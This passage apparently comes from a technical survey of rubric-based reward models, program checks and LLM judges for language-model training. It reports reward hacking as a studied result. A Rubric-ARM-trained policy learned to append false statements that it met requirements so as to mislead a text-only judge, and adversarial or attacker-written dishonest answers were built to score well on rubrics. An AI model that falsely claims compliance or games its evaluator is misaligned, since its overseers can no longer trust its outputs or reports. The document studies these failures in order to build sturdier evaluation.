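reward = α × answer reward + (1 − α) × rubric score

If α is 0.5, a response that has the right answer and meets 40% of the rubric by weight scores 0.70, while one that has the wrong answer and meets 90% scores 0.45. V-Rubrics, however, uses a large language model rather than a program to check whether the answer matches the reference. Having the reference makes this check much easier, but it still depends on the model's judgment.

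### Choosing checks for each instruction

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, choose the checks separately for each instruction. Their system, RewardAgent, starts with an ordinary reward model and adds the results of whichever checks suit the instruction. A language model called the router reads the instruction and a short description of each available check, then picks the ones to run. For an instruction x and a response y, the reward is:

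r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, aᵢ is the result of check i, and the sum covers only the checks the router picked. Peng and colleagues set all the weights, λ and the wᵢ, to 1.

One of RewardAgent's two checks covers constraints, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A language model finds the constraints and writes a Python script for each one. The script returns 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. If a script crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again. The check's result is the average over all the scripts.

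The other check tests factual accuracy. A language model lists the facts on which two responses differ, writes search queries about them, gathers evidence (by default from its own memory) and scores each response. Checking only the differences takes fewer queries than checking every claim. Peng and colleagues count both checks as verifiable signals, but only the constraint check is verifiable in the sense used here.

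The table shows how often the version built on GPT-4o mini chose the correct response from a pair. IFBench is Peng and colleagues' own set of 444 pairs, in which the correct response meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one.

| Version | RM-Bench (chat) | JudgeBench (knowledge) | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| Without the factual check | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
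| Without the constraint check | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Without either | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |

The constraint check raises accuracy by 15 points on IFBench, where constraints determine the better response in every pair. It makes little difference on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and accuracy on RM-Bench is slightly higher without it. The factual check accounts for most of the gains on those two tests, but the size of the JudgeBench gain is unclear because the reward model's accuracy without either check is reported as 58.8% in this comparison and 51.9% in the main results.

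Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 60.7% when the factual check used Google instead of the model's own knowledge. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading material.

Adding the scores together also makes the result depend on the reward model's scale. Suppose the reward model gives a 140-word warfarin note 0.10 and a 165-word note 0.14. The constraint check adds 1 to the shorter note for meeting the word limit, so that note wins by 1.10 to 0.14. A reward model with a larger scale might give the same notes 10 and 14, and then the note that breaks the limit wins by 14 to 11. Setting every weight to 1 therefore doesn't make the parts equally important, and a developer who changes the reward model has to set the weights again.

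### Choosing a check for each criterion

Each criterion in a rubric can have its own method of checking, so program checks can be limited to the criteria they suit. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), in which a language model writes a weighted checklist for each instruction. The model also writes a program for a checklist item, but only if it is highly confident that code can check the item exactly.

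The judge grades every item from 0 to 100, including items that have a program, and RLCF averages 25 of these grades. If an item has a program, RLCF then averages the judge's grade with the program's result, which is either 0 or 100. Suppose a 140-word warfarin note meets the word limit and a 170-word note exceeds it, but the judge overlooks the length and gives both 80 for that item. The program gives them 100 and 0, so their final grades are 90 and 40. Averaging only halves the judge's error, but it also halves the effect of a wrong program result.

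RLCF turns the scores into preference pairs and trains the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score rose from 77.3% to 78.6% on IFEval, a test of constraints that programs can check, and from 78.1% to 84.1% on InFoBench, which has more open-ended requirements. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the scores to 75.2% and 76.1%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the programs from that of the checklists. The programs were probably not the main reason for the improvement, because the gain was larger on the test with fewer program-checkable requirements, and the score on IFEval's strictest measure rose only from 72.5% to 72.6%.

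*Open Rubric System* (2026) also combines the two kinds of criteria. It checks verifiable criteria on each response separately and adapts the other criteria to the pair of responses that the judge is comparing.

### A judge that can run programs

In Liu and Wang's method, ReVeR, the judge decides when to use a program. The rubric is based on the instruction alone and, as in *OpenRubrics*, contains hard rules and principles. The judge reads one response at a time. When a criterion requires counting or matching text, the judge is supposed to write a short Python program, run it, and base its verdict on the output. It assesses all other criteria by reading the response. It can run up to three programs per response, so it has a chance to fix one that fails.

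A hard rule scores 0 or 1 and a principle scores from 0 to 100. With |P| principles, the total is:

score = (hard rules met) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × |P|)

The second part is always below 1, so meeting one more hard rule outweighs any difference in scores on the principles. This breaks the tie between warfarin notes A and B, which both scored 0.73 under the weighted sum. Suppose naming a painkiller and keeping to 150 words are hard rules, and the other three criteria are principles. Note A meets one hard rule and might score 90 on each principle, for a total of 1 + 270/303 = 1.89. Note B meets both hard rules and might score 90, 0 and 40 on the principles, for a total of 2 + 130/303 = 2.43.

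But all hard rules count equally. A 155-word note that names the painkillers meets one hard rule, and so does note A, which names none of them.

Access to Python is not enough by itself. Using the same procedure, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B chose the right response in 70.7% of pairs based on IFEval's constraints. After Liu and Wang trained it on a larger model's rubrics and judgments, it chose correctly in 81.4%. Rubric-ARM, which has twice as many parameters but no tools, scored 70.8%. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, where there is little to count, Rubric-ARM did better than the trained model, with 89.4% against 81.0%.

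Liu and Wang also used these reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. MulDimIF is another test of whether models follow constraints, and Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark where a judge picks the winner. Rubric-RM is the reward model from *OpenRubrics*.

| Reward | IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | IFEval responses that claim to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.0% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 1 of 541 |
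| Rubric-RM | 80.0% | 51.3% | 56.0% | 1 of 541 |
| Rubric-ARM | 73.8% | 39.3% | 62.0% | 56 of 541 |
| ReVeR | 81.1% | 58.7% | 52.5% | 2 of 541 |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM did best on Arena-Hard and worst at following instructions. Most of its Arena-Hard lead disappeared when the benchmark corrected for style. The policy had learned to end its responses with statements that it had met the requirements, but it failed 63% of the constraints on capital letters, compared with 4% before training. Such statements can mislead a judge that only reads the text, but they don't affect a program check such as a word count.

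Still, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of program checks, because ReVeR and Rubric-ARM also differ in their rubrics and in whether they compare responses or score them separately. Liu and Wang also trained each policy only once. Rubric-RM has no programs either, yet its policy almost never claimed to comply, so a judge without tools allows this kind of reward hacking but doesn't always cause it.

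A program also can't check a criterion that the rubric leaves out, and training a rubric generator to distinguish between responses can remove the criteria that are easiest to check. When Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's generator further, rewarding it whenever the rubric led the judge to the preferred response, average judging accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%. But on prompts about following instructions, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. The rubrics dropped requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish or entirely in capital letters. Two responses often tie on a yes/no rule, and the generator got no reward for a tie, so it learned to write more criteria with graded scores.

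### Hiding the answer from the model that reads the response

Yu and colleagues' method, RLR3, gives a language model less freedom than ReVeR does. They designed it for questions about images, where the final answer may be a number or a word but a good response also has to describe the image correctly and reason well. It works as follows:

1. Several strong models draft a rubric, and another model call merges the drafts. Each criterion has a tag, which either names a comparison program or is empty. The target value is kept separate from the criterion's text.
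2. If the tag names a program, a language model called the extractor reads the question, the response and the criterion, and copies out the value that the response gives. It sees neither the target nor the image. If the response gives no value, it should return a blank.
3. The program compares the extracted value with the target. There are programs for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image.
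4. If the tag is empty, the same language model acts as a judge. It reads a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1, again without seeing the image.

Suppose the image is a train timetable, the question is when the last train leaves, and the target is 18:15. The criterion's text is "gives the departure time of the last train", without the time. If a response gives 18:45, the extractor returns 18:45 and the program returns 0. An extractor given the target might wrongly extract 18:15 from a vague response, and one given the timetable might answer the question itself instead of extracting the response's answer.

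RLR3 combines the separate scores in a weighted sum with a gate for essential criteria. It first stretches the scores within each group of responses, because some programs give nearly equal scores to responses of different quality. For example, a transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both have a text similarity above 0.9. If three responses score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, all above the pass threshold, stretching changes the scores to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This gives GRPO clearer differences to learn from, but the gate also sets the reward to zero if a response only partly meets two essential criteria. A response that scores 0.91 on two essential transcriptions could therefore lose its whole reward because the others in its group did slightly better.

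In the warfarin rubric, only the 150-word limit needs a program. The program should count the words directly, because using an extractor would leave the counting to a language model. The other four criteria go to the judge. A program that checked for ibuprofen by searching for the word would pass a note that says "ibuprofen is fine" and fail one that warns against Advil, a brand of ibuprofen.

So the program determines 0.7 of the rubric's 3.7 points, or 19%. By comparison, 61% of criteria had a program in the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their extractor and judge. The benefits of RLR3 may therefore be much smaller for open-ended writing.

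### What RLR3 achieved

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads text and images, on three datasets. On each, they compared RLR3 with ordinary RLVR, which rewards only the final answer. The table gives the macro average over 15 benchmarks, which counts every benchmark equally. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5%.

| Training data | RLVR | RLR3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
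| ViRL | 76.4% | 77.7% | +1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4% | 78.1% | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4% | 78.2% | +0.8 |

RLR3 was ahead in 31 of the 45 individual comparisons, behind in 12 and tied in 2, though the differences are modest.

Yu and colleagues saved each model every 100 steps during training and reported the version with the best average on these same 15 benchmarks. With ten versions to choose from, the best score will be partly luck. They did this for both methods, so the comparison between them is less affected than the scores, but a method whose results fluctuate more would gain more. Choosing the version on a separate set of benchmarks would have avoided the problem.

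The text also contradicts the table about which dataset gained least. Yu and colleagues write that the gain is smaller on OpenMMR than on the other two datasets, and suggest this is because the rubrics for visual puzzles may lack detail. In the table, OpenMMR has the largest gain and DeepVision the smallest. Elsewhere they describe DeepVision as the dataset with visual puzzles, so they may have confused the names.

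The comparison doesn't show how much the program checks contributed, either. RLVR already uses program checks, and RLR3 adds a detailed rubric, a trained judge, stretched scores and a gate, any of which could explain the gain. To isolate the programs' effect, Yu and colleagues would have had to train a second policy on the same rubrics with the judge grading every criterion, which they didn't do.

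On 1,000 fixed, ordinary responses, the trained extractor and judge agreed with reference verdicts from several strong models on 95.0% of individual criteria, up from 71.7% before training. They were also tested for false positives on 1,000 responses constructed to be bad, 250 of each of four types. The adversarial ones use tricks that a search had shown to work, such as replacing the answer with impressive jargon.

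| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False positives: no final answer | False positives: plausible but wrong | False positives: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLR3 | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Without the comparison program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Target no longer hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

On irrelevant responses, the fourth type, every setup had about 2% false positives or fewer.

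The program helps on adversarial responses, but a developer who tested only ordinary ones would conclude that it was useless, since accuracy on those is slightly higher without it. The difference of three percentage points on 250 adversarial responses could be partly chance, but false positives rose on all four types when Yu and colleagues removed the program. Small differences like this can matter in training, where the policy may find a trick that works and repeat it.

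In one published case, the question asks which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The answer is "boiler", but the response describes a "main heat exchange vessel" and adds that the exact name depends on the diagram. The judge gave full credit because the description matched what a boiler does. The extractor found no name to copy, so the program gave 0.

### How the checks fail

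Even with the program, 18% of verdicts on adversarial responses were false positives. The rate was higher for criteria with a program (21.4%) than for those without one (13.7%), although the two groups contain different criteria and so aren't directly comparable. On plausible but wrong responses, the rate was lower for criteria with a program (3.2%) than for those without one (8.7%).

The weak point here is the extractor, not the comparison program. If a response works out two possible solutions to an equation and then chooses the wrong one, the extractor may copy the right one. The program then correctly matches this value to the target, and the response earns a reward for an answer it didn't give. Hiding the target from the extractor makes such mistakes less likely but can't prevent them, because the right value also appears in the response.

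A stricter alternative is to require the final answer in a fixed place, such as a marked box, and have a program copy whatever is there. A correct answer in the wrong place then gets no credit. This may be acceptable in training, where false positives often do more harm than false negatives, as Viswanathan and colleagues note from earlier work.

Another failure comes from forcing a criterion into a form that a program can check. Suppose a response must correctly place a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle. A rubric generator could set the target to "true" and have the extractor report whether the response gets this right. The program would then only compare the extractor's answer with "true", so the extractor would make the whole judgment even though the result looks like a verifiable reward. Yu and colleagues forbid this and let their generator use only the comparison programs that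 suit the current task.

Narrowing a criterion can also make it checkable by a program. For example, "says when to call a doctor" could become "contains the word doctor". The program will apply that rule perfectly, but a policy can satisfy it with "ask your doctor" without mentioning bleeding or any other reason to call.

Finally, the program itself may be faulty. When the larger model produced the training judgments for ReVeR, 29.1% of its programs crashed or ran out of time. Those failures produce an error message, but a program that runs and tests the wrong thing is harder to notice. For example, a word counter that splits text at spaces treats the dash before each bullet point as a word, so a 148-word note with five bullets would count as 153 words and exceed a 150-word limit.

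Sometimes a requirement is open to interpretation. IFEval has a strict version and a loose one, which also accepts a response if it would pass without its first line, its last line or its markdown emphasis. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM met all the constraints of a prompt 63.4% of the time under the strict version and 75.4% under the loose one. If a user asks for a reply entirely in capitals and the policy adds a last line in lower case, the strict check is probably closer to what the user wanted. The loose check may be closer when the policy only put a title in bold.

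Unit tests can reject correct code and accept faulty code. A test that checks for a particular error message will reject a correct program if the task never specified the message, and a set of tests that leaves out empty input will accept a program that crashes on it. If a faulty test rejects every response in a GRPO group, the prompt is wasted. A faulty test does more harm when a few responses pass by accident, because training then makes whatever those responses have in common more likely.

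RLR3 guards against some of this. When a trustworthy reference answer exists, the generator confirms that it meets every essential criterion. This catches a check that would reject the reference, but can miss one that accepts the reference and rejects a different correct answer. It would be safer to test each new program on several different good responses and a few deliberately wrong ones before using it as a reward.

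## Whether generated rubrics make judges more accurate

A judge can apply every criterion correctly, using programs where they fit, and still choose the wrong response if the rubric is bad. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the rubric matters by changing only the rubric each judge used. Each judge compared the responses in 1,147 preference pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with a rubric written by human experts.

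The experts also wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone. Two annotators each listed yes/no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists, dropping anything subjective or inessential. Most final rubrics had four to six criteria.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
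| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize their results as 40 to 47% for earlier judges and reward models, about 58% with generated rubrics and about 85% with human ones. This summary makes generated rubrics look more useful than they are, because Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 58% with its own rubrics, had already scored 56.4% without any. For the five strongest judges in the table, writing a rubric added 1.6 to 4.4 points, and switching to the human rubric added another 22 to 28.

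Several judges without a rubric scored below 50%, which is what guessing would give. This happened because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They took them from existing datasets and kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The prompt had several requirements, some of them unstated.
- The worse response looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
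- Judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they assessed the pair.

A judge that favors long answers will do badly on such pairs, and the third condition selects for pairs that judges mishandle. Judges score much higher on ordinary data. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric scored 55.2% on RubricBench but averaged 87.0% across the categories of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

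### Safety and other domains

The value of a generated rubric also depends on the subject. Here are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Domain | Share of pairs | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 36.5% | 26.5% | 61.3% | 79.7% |
| Coding | 23.9% | 46.9% | 58.7% | 92.6% |
| Science and maths | 23.8% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 89.2% |
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 71.0% |
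| Safety | 7.0% | 33.8% | 31.3% | 95.0% |

There are only about 80 safety pairs, so the drop from 33.8% to 31.3% amounts to two pairs. But the jump to 95.0% with human rubrics is far too large to be chance. Every other judge Zhang and colleagues tested with generated rubrics also scored badly on safety, between 25% and 39%.

They conclude that models overlook refusal as a possible requirement. That is probably right, but the prompt may also lack the necessary information, since a borderline request doesn't show whether the developer wants the model to refuse it. If the generator writes criteria for a helpful answer, a correct refusal will fail most of them. The developer could fix this with a few general rules about refusals that apply across prompts.

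Generated rubrics have similar trouble with requests that nobody can fulfil as written. One user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric requires the response to say so and to define what it does cover. The generated rubric requires specific libraries that the user never mentioned. With this rubric, the judge preferred a response that presented a partial converter as complete over one that admitted its limits.

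Spending more computing time on generated rubrics didn't help. When Gemini 3 Flash sampled more rubrics for each prompt, its accuracy stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%, and GPT-4o mini's fell slightly, from 48.0% with 4 rubrics to 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini scored 75.4% with just two human criteria picked at random and 85.3% with eight. The generators were mostly writing the wrong criteria. Across five methods, they recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of what they wrote matched no human criterion. (As noted for Dhole's similar measure, an unmatched criterion can still be sensible.)

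### Why human rubrics stop at 85%

Even with human rubrics, the best judges get about 15% of the pairs wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to real ambiguity about which response is better and partly to judges misapplying good criteria. In one published case, the rubric requires a complete, ready-to-use replacement for a function. The judge writes that response B doesn't provide one, then picks B because it explains the problem better. The gate for essential criteria described earlier would have prevented this. In another case, both responses meet every criterion, and the judge invents a new one to break the tie.

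Applying a rubric also takes some ability. GPT-4o mini reached only 73.4% with the same human rubrics that brought the other judges to between 82% and 85%.

Some of the remaining errors come from the human rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* repeated the test with GPT-OSS-120B, which got 194 pairs wrong with the human rubrics. It got 152 of those right with a different set of criteria, described below. Some of that improvement will be luck, but in one example the human rubric was at fault. The user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The rubric rewarded completeness, so the judge chose a long email full of topics the user hadn't asked for. *Support Vector Rubrics* attributes the 42 pairs that the judge got wrong both times to matters of taste (18), the judge's limits (19) and probable labeling mistakes (5). So the 85% ceiling is partly a limit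 on how well judges apply criteria, but better criteria could still raise it.

### The comparison without a rubric

The measured benefit of a generated rubric also depends on how the judge is prompted without one. In RubricBench, a judge with no rubric had to give its verdict without reasoning first. *Support Vector Rubrics* instead asked the judge to reason thoroughly and warned it not to favor long responses. With that prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, compared with 40.2% in RubricBench. Its score fell to 51.8% when it wrote its own rubric.

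The five judges in that test averaged 57.4% accuracy without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-written one. The effect ranged from a gain of 7.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a loss of 6.1 points for Qwen3.5-397B.

The missing reasoning would explain why the two studies disagree about GPT-4o mini. Unlike GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B normally reason before they answer, whatever the prompt, and each one's score without a rubric differed by at most about three points between the studies. Some of the benefit that RubricBench found for generated rubrics, perhaps including much of DeepSeek-V3.2's 19-point gain, may therefore come from making the judge reason before it answers.

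### Where generated rubrics do harm

On more ordinary pairs, a generated rubric often makes the judge worse. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three judges with and without a generated rubric in *Beyond Rubrics*. The judge chooses between two responses in RewardBench and among four in most of RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Who wrote the rubric | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no rubric | 57.0% | 82.4% |
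| Qwen3-8B | the judge | 50.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM's generator | 51.6% | 78.6% |
| Rubric-ARM's judge | no rubric | 62.0% | 85.5% |
| Rubric-ARM's judge | Rubric-ARM's generator | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no rubric | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | the judge | 68.7% | 88.0% |

The Rubric-ARM result is the most surprising, because its judge was trained to use this kind of rubric but was still six points more accurate on RewardBench without one. The training seems to have improved the judge's general ability to evaluate responses, and the rubric then seems to have interfered with it.

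*Support Vector Rubrics* found an even larger loss for GPT-OSS-120B. When the model wrote its own rubrics, its average across the categories of the three ordinary benchmarks fell from 87.0% to 78.5%, although its score on RubricBench rose from 55.2% to 59.0%. The reason may be that a rubric replaces the judge's overall impression. This can help on RubricBench, where that impression is often wrong, but hurt on ordinary pairs, where it is usually right.

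The experiments by Shen and colleagues, described earlier, also support this. In three of the four combinations of judge and dataset, rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered the judge's accuracy by more than 9 points. They report that RRD overcomes this problem and significantly improves judges' accuracy. But when *Support Vector Rubrics* reproduced RRD with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, RRD scored 57.6% on RubricBench, slightly below the 59.0% for ordinary self-written rubrics. A competing group ran that reproduction, so it may not show RRD at its best.

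There are positive results too. Liu and colleagues tested CDRRM, whose generator reads both responses before writing the rubric. They report that their 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 88.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter judge. However, they also trained their judge on their own data, so this comparison doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed.

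### Proposed causes

Yue and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to classify 200 failures from each domain of RewardBench 2. The failures were all by Qwen3-8B, using rubrics it had written itself. The most common fault was a missing criterion (34.2%), followed by misaligned or rigid criteria (24.1%). *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes both faults. An example of the second is a rubric for a haiku about winter that gives points for at least five academic citations. Other rubrics require a particular tool when several would work, or penalize a reasonable caveat.

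These percentages describe only the failures. Rubrics that led to the right verdict may have had the same faults, and the judge might have failed on many of these prompts anyway.

Yue and colleagues blame the faults mainly on the generator not seeing the responses. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets unchanged. A natural rubric requires the column to exist, each total to equal the sum of its row, and the other sheets to stay as they were. The gap in this rubric becomes clear only when someone compares actual attempts. One uses formulas. Another pastes in the same numbers as constants and meets every criterion, though its totals will be wrong as soon as a monthly figure changes.

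Liu and Wang defend writing the rubric from the task alone because they want it to contain every requirement that an acceptable response must meet, including those that both current responses meet. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also recommends writing the rubric before seeing the attempt, because a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step tailors its criteria to what the agent did. Its main criticism of generated rubrics is that they contain "phantom criteria", requirements that the task never stated.

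In RubricBench, human experts' rubrics worked far better than generated ones, even though the experts didn't see the responses either. This is strong evidence that the missing responses aren't the only reason generated rubrics do worse. The experts mostly had a better idea of what mattered in the task, though reading the responses may well help a generator.

The harm also varies by type of question. When Qwen3-8B used rubrics from Rubric-ARM's generator, its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions fell from 69.6% to 41.1%, while its accuracy on precise instructions rose from 30.0% to 39.4%. A prompt that asks for precise formatting contains most of its own criteria, so the generator only has to copy them, but prompts rarely state the limits of acceptable help.

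### A judge that can reject a rubric

If some generated rubrics help and others mislead, the judge could learn to tell them apart. This is the idea behind Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*. They first measured how much the quality of a rubric matters, using difficult pairs from RM-Bench in which the worse response has the better style. For each pair, a model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 rated them from 1 to 5. On 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric, a Qwen3-8B judge scored as follows:

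| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Random | 62.4% |
| Rated good (4 or 5) | 74.7% |
| Rated bad (1 or 2) | 49.3% |

The judge clearly responds to the rubric, and the effects of good and bad rubrics roughly cancel out when rubrics are chosen at random. But the rubrics' ratings depended partly on how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one. A rubric could therefore earn a high rating by favoring the labeled winner, and selecting such rubrics for a new pair would require knowing which response was better.

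C2 uses the labels only in training. The untrained model writes 16 rubrics for each pair after reading the prompt and both responses. It then judges the pair with each rubric, and C2 records how the probability of the correct verdict changes. Suppose the probability is 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises it to 80% counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 55% counts as neither, because the judge would still choose correctly. C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair.

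A generator then learns from these rubric pairs, through DPO, to write helpful rubrics. The judge trains with GRPO and earns one reward for the right verdict and another for correctly labeling the rubric as helpful or misleading. In use, if the judge labels a rubric as misleading, it judges the two responses again without a rubric.

The Qwen3-8B version of C2 scored an average of 78.5% on four benchmarks. A judge trained on the same preference pairs but without rubrics scored 74.7%, or 75.6% when it used rubrics written by the untrained model. The version built on Tulu 3 8B, a weaker model, improved from 55.0% to 58.3%. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much text per verdict, but it stayed about two points ahead on RewardBench when the ordinary judge used equal compute for majority voting.

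C2's main benefit is protection against bad rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara changed the mix from 90% good rubrics to 90% bad ones, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. With the weaker Tulu model, C2 sometimes rejected useful rubrics, and it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good (51% against 53%).

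Removing the judge's ability to reject rubrics also reduced accuracy more than using an untrained generator did. For the Qwen version, average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 83.5% to 81.2% without rejection and to 82.0% with the untrained generator. The gap is small, but it suggests that a developer who can't improve the rubrics could still make the judge more accurate by letting it reject them.

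### Criteria learned from many pairs

*Support Vector Rubrics* argues that generated rubrics describe what a good response looks like, while a judge needs criteria that separate two similar responses. Its method, SVR, builds one bank of criteria from labeled pairs and picks a few for each new prompt instead of writing a new rubric.

1. A language model reads pairs from HelpSteer3, the set of human preferences mentioned earlier, and proposes criteria that the preferred response meets better than the other.
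2. A small network learns which criteria suit which prompts, based on the words in the prompt. Each criterion also gets a weight that applies to every prompt.
3. The method finds the pairs that the current criteria judge wrongly or only narrowly get right. A model writes new responses for these prompts that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one, and then proposes criteria that would catch them.
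4. The method removes weak and duplicate criteria and starts another round. After three rounds, the bank contains 1,024 criteria.

To compare two responses, the judge considers the six criteria with the highest weights for the prompt. The result is the sum

F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

where αᵢ(x) is how relevant criterion i is to prompt x, wᵢ is its general weight, and zᵢ records which response does better on it. The value of zᵢ is 1.25 if only the first response meets the criterion and the judge also prefers it on that criterion, and −1.25 in the opposite case. If both meet it or both fail, the judge's preference still counts for 0.25 either way.

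Suppose the bank has two criteria for the warfarin prompt: "answers the user's actual question", with a combined weight of 0.5, and "uses plain language", with a combined weight of 0.2. Of the two notes, B meets only the first criterion and A meets only the second. Comparing B with A gives F = 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.375, which is positive, so B wins.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, close to the 83.1% this judge scored with human rubrics. Four other judges using the bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

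There are reasons to doubt that this closes the gap. RubricBench draws some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. The researchers removed the 4.86% of training examples whose text overlapped with their benchmarks, but SVR could still have learned HelpSteer3's general preferences. Accuracy was also 81.5% when the judge used only one criterion per prompt, and it fell to 64.3% when all six counted equally, so most of the accuracy seems to come from a single heavily weighted criterion. Many RubricBench pairs may share a pattern that a few general criteria can detect, such as a worse response full of unrequested material.

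On the three ordinary benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, about the same as the 87.0% for the judge without a rubric. It did much better on precise instructions (81.9% against 67.5%) but worse on safety, where accuracy fell from 91.4% to 82.8% on RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2. The bank has only 33 safety criteria. It also has no criterion for whether the response did the task. When a user wanted help polishing a personal statement, SVR ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the finished text.

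Yue and colleagues also replace instance-specific rubrics with reusable guidance. Their method, Eval-Skill, writes one guide per domain, containing a procedure for comparing responses and principles for particular situations. It tries several versions on 100 labeled examples and keeps the one that works best. On RewardBench 2, the guides raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.0% to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%. Qwen's accuracy on safety rose from 69.6% to 93.3%, which supports using standing rules for refusals.

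Both methods learn from labeled examples from the benchmark or one of its sources, so they may partly learn the habits of particular annotators. Still, information about what people in a domain usually want seems to help a judge more than a rubric that a model tailored to the prompt without that information.

### Tasks that have no honest answer

RubricBench includes examples of impossible requests. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 169 tasks to test how often generated rubrics reward a false answer to such requests over an honest one. Each task has a small set of documents and a question that pushes for a conclusion the documents can't support.

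In one task, the user demands a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection, so an honest response would say that they don't provide this probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials means no effect. A response that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest response scored 36.

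Testing a rubric takes four steps. A generator writes the rubric from the question and the documents. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and an honest one. Opus 5 then checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, a prewritten list of what an honest answer must say and must not claim. The attack succeeds if the answer violates the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

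The table shows how often attacks succeeded for six of the eleven generators. The hard tasks are those that at least two of three reference generators had already failed, so results on them overstate how common the problem is.

| Generator | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
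| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% |

Newer and larger models mostly write safer rubrics, but even the best fail on some tasks. Part of the failure rate is chance, since the average rate fell from 98% to 82% when Qin and colleagues had Haiku write three rubrics for each hard task. Telling the generator to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, but Qin and colleagues didn't check whether these rubrics also rewarded refusing questions that do have an answer.

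Rubrics written to match the certificates failed on none of the 45 hard tasks. This shows that a rubric can resist these attacks, but the test favors these rubrics because the same certificate determines both what the rubric rewards and whether an answer counts as dishonest.

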